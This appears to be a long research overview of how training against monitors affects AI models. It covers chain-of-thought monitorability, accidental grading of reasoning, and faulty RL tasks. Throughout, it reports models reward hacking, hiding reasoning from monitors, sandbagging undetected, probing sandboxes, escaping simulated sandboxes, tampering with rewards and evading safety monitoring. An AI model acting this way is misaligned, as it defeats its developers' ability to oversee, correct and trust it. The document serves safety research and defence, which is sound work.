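average penalty = λ × p × r

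Halving p, the rate of misbehaviour, reduces the penalty by the same amount as halving r, the rate at which the monitor catches it.

The task score can even favour the second. In an invented example, honest attempts pass 30% of the time and cheating always passes. A pass adds 1 point to the reward, and the penalty subtracts 1.

| What the model does | Average task score | Average penalty | Average reward |
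|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats in 40% of attempts, monitor catches 90% | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Cheats in 20% of attempts, monitor catches 90% | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Never cheats | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cheats in 40% of attempts, monitor catches 45% | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

A model that hides half its cheating from the monitor gets more reward than one that stops cheating. Each cheat gets an average reward of 1 − r, where r is the monitor's recall, so cheating is rewarded more than honest work whenever recall is below 70%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 35%, but it also doubles the penalty for honest work that the monitor wrongly flags.

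A model won't always learn to hide its cheating. Training can only strengthen what the model does in some of its attempts, and a good monitor catches most cheating attempts, so the model may learn to cheat less instead. But in a large run, a few cheats will get past the monitor by chance, and training then strengthens whatever they had in common.

Reasoning is easier to disguise than actions. If a monitor checks whether a test file has changed, a model that cheats by overwriting the file has to stop doing so to pass. If the monitor checks for suspicious reasoning instead, the model can leave out the incriminating sentence and still overwrite the file.

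### Experiments in training against a monitor

The concern about penalising reasoning goes back to an OpenAI experiment published in March 2025. The researchers penalised a reasoning model during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The model still cheated in some attempts but learned not to write the reasoning that would have revealed the cheating to the monitor.

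In a later experiment, reported in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a model solved arithmetic problems while a monitor judged whether its written reasoning was good enough to reach the answer. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model solved the problems and the monitor judged its reasoning accurately. When they also explicitly rewarded the model each time the monitor rejected its reasoning, it learned to write reasoning that the monitor always rejected, while still aiming for correct answers. It did this partly by putting some of the reasoning outside the section set aside for it.

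The researchers then tried to repair the damage by adding a third reward, for reasoning that was informative by the model's own measure. In one run the model stopped fooling the monitor, but in others it didn't. A private code could in principle earn all three rewards, because the model would understand it and the monitor wouldn't. The experiment shows that a model can learn to get a particular verdict from its monitor, but it is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary penalty has this effect, because no developer would deliberately reward a model for fooling its monitor.

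*Steering RL Training*, a project from the MATS research training programme, compared two ways of using a monitor. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small openly available model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function testing its solution with one of its own. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of cases. Without countermeasures, it discovered the loophole within about 100 training steps in every run, and the trained models cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems.

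One countermeasure subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged answers. The other, screening, left flagged answers out of the weight update. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced cheating to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The small remainder arose because some answers replaced the test function but also solved the problem. The monitor didn't count these as cheating, so training continued to strengthen the habit of replacing the function.

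With imperfect monitors, penalties still suppressed cheating better than screening did. Claude Haiku 4.5, as the monitor, caught about 85–95% of the cheats during training but judged only half of all answers correctly because it raised so many false alarms. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, but with screening the model learned to cheat in two of three runs. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Penalties also did slightly more harm to the model's programming, because a false alarm then pushes the model away from good code, while under screening it only wastes that code.

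The one penalty run that failed fits the break-even calculation above. The penalty equaled the reward for a correct solution, so a flagged cheat scored about as much as a wrong answer. But this monitor was wrong on 10% of answers, and a cheat it missed kept its full reward. On hard problems, where most honest attempts failed, cheating therefore earned more reward on average than an honest attempt.

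The researchers also looked for signs that the model had learned to exploit the monitors. In runs that ended in cheating, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training. In one run, the answers grew unusually long, and the language-model monitor was worse at judging long answers. In another, the model added unnecessary comments and misleading explanations to its code, and the activation probe missed more of its cheats. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because it comes from very few runs.

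All of these runs lasted 200 steps and used a small model whose chain of thought the researchers had switched off. The comparison is useful evidence about penalising actions, but it can't show what happens to written reasoning.

### Chains of thought scored by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep the chain of thought from affecting the reward, and both have failed at times. In these cases, a grader received the model's reasoning along with its answer, so training discouraged anything in the reasoning that lowered the score.

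Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases. Graders could see the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this. A technical error then exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. A second error, which Anthropic reported with Mythos Preview in April 2026, affected about 8% of RL episodes. It had also gone unnoticed in the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage of Anthropic's report, quoted in a comment on Redwood's post, this error occurred in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, in office work, and in a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

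In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had not avoided the problem, though Redwood's post had earlier praised it for apparently doing so. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI found the cases by building a system that automatically detects such scoring and running it on the records of earlier training.

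Anthropic traced its errors to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments. It froze changes to these environments for about a month starting in April and rebuilt the software, adding technical measures that make accidental scoring of the reasoning less likely.

Redwood thinks simple checks would have caught the larger Anthropic error. Inspecting exactly what the grader received in 100 random cases would have had a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one of the affected 8%. For the earlier error, which affected 0.01%, the chance would have been only about 1%. A developer can also test for this kind of error automatically by changing only the reasoning in a stored rollout and seeing whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

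The repeated errors matter beyond their immediate effect because a developer can't argue that its models' reasoning is trustworthy without knowing what the graders read. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more likely as developers hand more of the work to AI agents, which tend to focus on what somebody might check.

### What the accidental scoring changed

OpenAI looked for damage using a measure introduced in its 2025 paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The paper's 13 evaluations are of three kinds. Some change the task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.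 The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable result, such as whether the model cheated.

OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. The company also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Separately, it compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds disagreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning but had slightly different instructions.

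According to Redwood's review, this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large effect but could miss a small one that matters. If GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a harmful goal of its own in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader penalized only those, the penalty would apply to 0.1% of 1.5% of rollouts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

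Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action when the model took one, but it would no longer give early evidence that the model had such a goal. The review estimates a roughly 3% chance that the scoring suppressed this evidence.

The amount of training makes the question harder to settle. The run might have involved ten trillion tokens, according to a guess in the review. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of the affected 1.5%, that would still be 1.5 billion tokens, probably more than in almost any published experiment on how RL damages monitorability. All but one of OpenAI's own experiments exposed more samples to this pressure than the training of any affected model had. OpenAI found no substantial change in the features it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but a rare admission might disappear faster than a general style.

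There is less evidence about the Claude models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that they write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, though he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. Claude doesn't separate its thinking sharply from its answers, so training that improves the answers probably changes the thinking too.

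This spillover is a problem for every developer, because they all score answers. A model can also inherit uninformative reasoning if its developer trains it on text written by an earlier model. In its review, Redwood considers both effects plausibly more important than the small amount of accidental scoring, and warns against focusing too much on the accidents.

### Observing, discarding, penalising or stopping

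A developer whose monitor flags a training rollout has four main options.

| Option | What happens to the flagged rollout | What the model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | It counts as usual | To repeat the bad behaviour, if it scored well |
| Discard | The weight update leaves it out | To misbehave in ways the monitor misses, since those rollouts still count |
| Penalise actions, not reasoning | Its score falls because of what the model did | To avoid the action, or to disguise it |
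| Stop the run | Staff correct the task and may return to an earlier checkpoint | Little about the monitor, if they discard the affected training |

If the monitor's verdict doesn't affect the reward, training puts no pressure on the model to hide its behaviour from the monitor, so the monitor's results remain a fair measure of that behaviour. But if a cheat earned a high score, training makes it more likely, and the developer has to deal with the tasks that rewarded it.

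Discarding flagged rollouts still affects what the model learns. If a monitor catches 90% of cheats and the developer discards them, the remaining 10% still receive a reward. Over many updates, this favours whatever made those cheats hard to catch. Redwood points out in its post on Anthropic that selecting against the reward hacking a developer can see may only push the model towards kinds that go undetected. Discarding still affects the model less than a penalty would, because a penalty also pushes it away from the flagged answers.

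Stopping a run selects far less strongly for evasion than penalizing individual actions does. Staff might make a handful of such decisions in a run, compared with thousands or millions of penalties, so the model gets very little information about the monitor. But Anthropic lost three days of training when it returned to an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and no developer could do that for every flag.

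A developer can also train with one monitor and keep another entirely out of training to measure the result. This works only if the tricks that fool the first monitor don't fool the second. If a model learned to write very long answers because they confused one language-model monitor, those answers might well confuse another.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic differ

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was adding alignment reward models, which identify unsafe or misaligned behaviour and discourage it through the reward, throughout RL for its most capable models. The company wants these graders to cover more tasks and to judge more consistently. It had also written on its alignment blog in April that it aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure directly" on chains of thought. Together, these statements amount to a policy of grading the model's actions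 but not its reasoning.

OpenAI's 2025 study gives the argument for this division. If training never penalizes what a model writes in its chain of thought, it creates no direct incentive to hide anything there, and the useful parts of the reasoning remain because they help the model reach good answers.

Anthropic was more cautious with its classifier against sandbox escapes, and modified the RL version to avoid rewarding evasion. In RL, blocking a tool call and ending the task could act as a penalty even if nothing was subtracted from the score. If a blocked rollout scored 0 while other attempts at the task averaged 0.4, the weight update would push the model away from everything in the blocked rollout, including whatever triggered the classifier. Anthropic hasn't explained how it changed the RL version, but one way to reduce the incentive to evade the classifier would be to leave blocked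 rollouts out of the update.

OpenAI's approach has better experimental support as a way of changing behaviour, since penalties suppressed cheating more reliably than screening in *Steering RL Training*. A model that loses no reward for attacking an outside system also has little reason to stop if the attack helps it finish the task. The argument for Anthropic's approach is that a classifier guarding a sandbox has to keep working during the run. If training teaches the model to evade the classifier, the developer loses that protection and may not notice, because the number of alarms would also fall if the model stopped attacking.

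The two companies' approaches overlap more than this suggests. Anthropic also trains its models to behave well, and reports evidence that such training can substantially reduce reward hacking. OpenAI also runs monitors to alert staff. The companies differ mostly on whether the same detector should both affect the reward and alert staff. OpenAI hasn't said how similar its reward models are to its monitors. If they are similar, a model that learns to satisfy the reward models may become harder for the monitors to catch.

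Hiding a model's reasoning from graders doesn't completely remove the pressure on that reasoning either. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2025 study that a model might find high-scoring answers more easily if it avoids lines of thought that tend to lead to bad answers, and that limits on the length of reasoning encourage a model to write less of it.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

At the end of 2025, the evidence on large training runs was fairly reassuring. OpenAI had tracked monitorability through two of its frontier RL runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. The company warned that two runs were limited evidence and that much larger runs might turn out differently.

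On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and sometimes it could get through sabotage tasks undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks Astra may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

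OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. But the system card, the technical document published with the model, also describes a decline in the company's standard evaluations, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The system card calls the decline "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths, according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. The instructions therefore can't be the only cause of the decline.

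The cause of the decline in monitorability is uncertain. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and could let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Larger models can also do more of their thinking in their activations, and the spillover from scoring answers could have contributed. In its overview, OpenAI credits improved grading during RL with part of Astra's better behaviour, but doesn't link that grading to the loss of monitorability. The experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) didn't necessarily blame the looped design for the decline. They were more worried that other companies would copy it and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an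 industry-wide standard.

The decline makes some of the good news about Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of flags depends on p × r, as the penalty does. If Sol misbehaved in 2% of tasks and the monitor caught 90% of those cases, the monitor would flag 1.8% of Sol's tasks. It would flag 0.9% of Astra's tasks if Astra misbehaved half as often, or if Astra misbehaved just as often but the monitor caught only 45% of cases. Better behaviour probably explains much of the drop, because OpenAI's other alignment tests also show improvement and many harmful actions are visible without the reasoning, but we can't tell how much from the number of flags alone.

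OpenAI has concluded that it needs ways of checking alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. It is also bringing in outside evaluators. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a 16 November agreement under which Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. Two of the claims they will assess are that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, and that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will have access to checkpoints, training data and records of when OpenAI intervened in training. It plans to publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, though OpenAI may ask it to leave out confidential evidence.

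## Faulty training tasks and how they are found

When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor, developers have more reason to make sure that training doesn't reward bad behaviour. They can do this by checking the training tasks, without having to rely on what the model writes. When Anthropic tried new offline monitors on transcripts of its incidents, they missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, because the model's reasoning had led them to classify the environment as simulated.

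### How one fault affects a training run

Two faults in training tasks matter most. In an exploitable task, the grader gives a high score to work that doesn't solve the problem. In an impossible task, no honest attempt can pass, for instance because a file is missing or the stored answer is wrong. If a task has both faults, the model can earn a reward only by cheating.

If a model scores 0 in all 64 attempts at an impossible task, it learns nothing. But if it finds a shortcut in one attempt and scores 1, the average is 1/64, or about 0.02, and that attempt's score is 0.98 above the average. Training then rewards only the shortcut. If the task were possible and 32 honest attempts had also passed, the average would be about 0.52. The shortcut's score would be only 0.48 above the average, and the update would strengthen honest work as well.

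The shortcut can be rare at first. If the model finds it in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average, it has about a 6% chance of finding it at least once in 64 attempts. But if 100 tasks built from the same template share the fault, the model makes 6,400 attempts and the chance rises to over 99%. Each time the shortcut is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to use it again. In the MATS experiment, a small model went from almost never using a loophole to using it on most problems.

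Auriel, who has spent years building production models, warns on the site Latent Space that broken environments do more harm than a little noise. Random scoring errors partly cancel out because they push the weights in different directions, but a loophole pushes them the same way every time.

An exploitable task doesn't always teach a model to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the group's first attempts to produce cheating directly through RL failed. A model has to come across a shortcut before training can reinforce its use, and a more capable model presumably finds more shortcuts.

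### What OpenAI's training rewarded

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the training records of the models involved for behaviour that might explain it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw in the setup that gave it access to the original program, copied the program into its submission and received a high reward. According to OpenAI, the agent had briefly wondered in its reasoning whether this was allowed, then concluded: "We just need solve. Fine."

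Unlike that task, setting a post's time on an imitation social network had no legitimate solution, but an agent still earned a reward for it by taking full control of its machine.

OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. Agents mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. In one of the runs, agents also went out of bounds more often as training continued, for example by searching for hidden files or grading code, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of their tools. OpenAI reports that they did this particularly often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

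The rewards are a plausible cause of the rise, since OpenAI confirmed that some of this behaviour earned them. But a model that is becoming more capable might probe more successfully, and so more often, for other reasons. OpenAI has published the trend for only part of one run, without a comparison run on repaired tasks. It says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

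OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It also tries to repair faulty tasks, but unstable infrastructure and the scale of its runs make it hard to ensure that every task has an honest solution. A sound task can become impossible while a service it relies on is down. A review before training can't catch this, so developers also have to check tasks during a run.

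### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat, and it has been building tools to detect bad habits in RL since then. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. People then judged the environments it flagged.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was writing excessive disclaimers and leaving notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. Anthropic traced the notes to environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer. It changed those environments before resuming training because the model could otherwise have learned the same habits again.

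The notes show why a habit can be hard to trace to its source. The model had learned this one elsewhere, so someone who inspected only the tasks where the notes looked strange would have found nothing wrong with those tasks.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faults were accumulating faster than staff could filter or repair them. It had also discovered that it had accidentally scored its models' reasoning, which led it to find other problems in the old code behind its environments. Because of these problems, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for a month, starting in April.

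During the freeze, Anthropic set a specification that every reward and environment now has to meet. It asked the people responsible for the environments to test and repair them. It also rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to be certified again before entering another training run.

Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix during the freeze. The faults included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfigurations, so the share that a model could exploit was probably smaller. The flagged environments were in the mix even though Anthropic had been screening for such faults for several generations of models.

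### How to find and repair an exploitable task

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, an audit from outside the large developers, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect solutions that would pass a programming task's tests, then ran them in the task's own container. In a sample of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, 14 (about 29%) accepted at least one wrong solution. The first round of attempts exposed nine of these, and two more rounds, which drew on records of the earlier failures, exposed the other five. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, 4 of 16 usable tasks accepted a wrong solution after one attempt per task.

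Because the samples are so small, the true rates could plausibly be from 18% to 42% for the first collection and from 10% to 50% for the second. All 14 exploitable SWE-bench tasks came from two of the 12 software projects, so the rate may vary greatly with the source of the tasks.

Rajan also analyzed the results of 134 model submissions to the benchmark. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, models passed the exploitable ones about 14 percentage points more often, as we would expect if models were getting credit for wrong work. But all 134 submissions faced the same 49 tasks, so if the two projects happened to be easier for models, that would affect every result.

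Repairing the tasks was harder than finding them. For each of 11 tasks, a language model wrote extra tests meant to reject the wrong solutions, and a second model judged whether the tests would work. The second model approved the tests for 10 of the 11. Rajan then ran a sample of eight approved tests, and only one worked as intended. Six of the others failed even when the program was correct. One of those six expected a function to decode text when it was supposed to encode it.

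Rajan therefore added a step that ran every new test on a known correct solution before the test went to the judge. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed this check. Only three of the 11 tasks would have counted as repaired without replacements for the failed tests, but nine did when the model could try again.

A test that rejects the correct solution makes the task impossible, so a careless repair can replace one serious fault with the other. Running the test on a correct solution prevents this, but it doesn't show that the test would reject a wrong solution. Rajan's procedure still relies on the judge to decide this, although a developer could check by running the test on the wrong solution too.

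The table lists some common faults and ways to look for them.

| Fault | Example | A check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts wrong work | Tests that an incorrect program can pass | Ask a model to write wrong solutions, then run them |
| No honest solution exists | A spreadsheet task that needs files the agent can't open | Run a known correct solution in the same sandbox |
| A tool fails during training | A search service that is down for an hour | Look for a sudden drop in the pass rate |
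| A prompt or reward teaches an odd habit | Notes to a reviewer who isn't there | Search other tasks for the same habit |

### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and that the faults it missed contributed to the ones that happened. To see what a model would do without quality control, Anthropic trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments that it knew were exploitable. Monitors had caught models cheating in some of these environments during actual training runs, and reviewers had found loopholes in others.

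Anthropic then tested the model in simulated scenarios that drew on the Hugging Face attack and on AISI's test of Mythos 5, with another language model writing the result of every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated machines belonging to its developer and to outside organisations. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

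Anthropic ran the same hacking scenarios on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its publicly available models. None misbehaved to the same degree.

According to Anthropic's longer account on its Alignment Science blog, how often the trained model cheated depended heavily on the situation. It cheated in 37% of cases in one comparison, but in 97% when the task was impossible. It seemed normal in ordinary chat, and an automated audit of its general alignment scored it slightly better than before. Such an audit would have given a developer who relied on it no warning, which is a strong reason to examine the training tasks directly.

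The experiment gives good evidence that exploitable tasks can cause this kind of behaviour, because the same model behaved better before it trained on them. The comparison with public models is weaker, since those models differ in many other ways. It is also unclear how much faulty tasks contributed to the real incidents. Every environment in the experiment was exploitable, whereas Anthropic flagged little more than a tenth of its production mix, and that share includes several kinds of fault.

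Simulation also makes the results less certain, because the model may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial and treated the attack as part of a game. A language model that invents the results of commands may also let an attack succeed where a real server would have stopped it. The tests are therefore evidence about what the model was willing to try, but not about what it could have achieved. The model might also have been more careful with systems it believed were real.

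Other research supports the general link. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outside researchers tried to reproduce the result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, but they note that they don't know the details of Anthropic's environments and have no access to Claude's weights. Anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment with 80 environments would face the same obstacles.

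Faulty tasks don't explain all bad behaviour. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 showed in its incident and found no single cause. Such reasoning occurred in RL runs but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding environments that train good behaviour reduced it, so developers have a remedy besides repairing faulty tasks.

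### Backlogs and dismissed flags

Careful authors can still produce faulty tasks. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians reviewed for correctness and ambiguity. FrontierMath is a test rather than a training set, but if a developer trained on a problem with a wrong stored answer, a model that solved it correctly would score 0, and only a model that found or guessed the wrong answer would earn the reward.

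Large-scale production makes such mistakes harder to catch. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that it is hard to produce more tasks without losing quality, largely because someone has to coordinate more task builders and maintain good checks. Redwood Research speculates that Anthropic accidentally scored reasoning because many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was directly responsible for checking all of them.

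Human reviewers can also let faults through. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer than they should have been. Suppose that 1,000 environments are faulty and the automated review flags 900 of them. If reviewers dismiss 10% of those correct flags, 90 faulty environments stay in training in addition to the 100 that the automated review missed, which nearly doubles the total.

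In this example, two thirds of the flags are correct, compared with fewer than one in 100 in the earlier example of monitoring 10 million rollouts. Faulty tasks are much more common than seriously bad runs, so reviewers have less reason to assume that a flag is a false alarm. Keeping a faulty task is also worse than removing a sound one, because it affects every later attempt at the task, while removing a sound task loses a little training material. It would make sense to hold back a flagged task until someone has shown that it is sound. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who build the environments to make the flags more accurate.

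### When a shortcut counts as cheating

Reviewers may also disagree about whether a task is faulty. OpenAI points out that developers often want an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies, which makes it difficult to decide during training what counts as cheating. Reading a project's version history to understand a bug is good programming practice. But if a training task uses an old bug and the history includes the later repair, an agent can copy that repair. Whether this is cheating depends on what the task is supposed to teach, and the grader may check only that the program now works.

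A task's author can remove the later history or state in the prompt which sources are allowed. For cases the author didn't foresee, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for correctly recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so it can earn a reward on an impossible task without cheating.

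But an agent should be rewarded for declaring a task broken only when the task really is broken. Suppose an agent solves a hard but sound task 20% of the time and gets a reward of 1 each time it succeeds. If it could get 0.5 just for declaring the task broken, it would get more reward on average by always doing so. Grading these reports therefore requires knowing which tasks are broken, so the developer could include some that it has broken on purpose.

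Developers can also use deliberately faulty tasks to test a trained model. EleutherAI proposes to study whether "canaries", easily exploitable problems in an evaluation set, can reveal that a model has started to cheat. Anthropic has added to its pre-release tests a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. A model passes if it stops and reports the problem, but it may do so only because it recognises the exercise as a test. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about what their grader will reward without special prompting.
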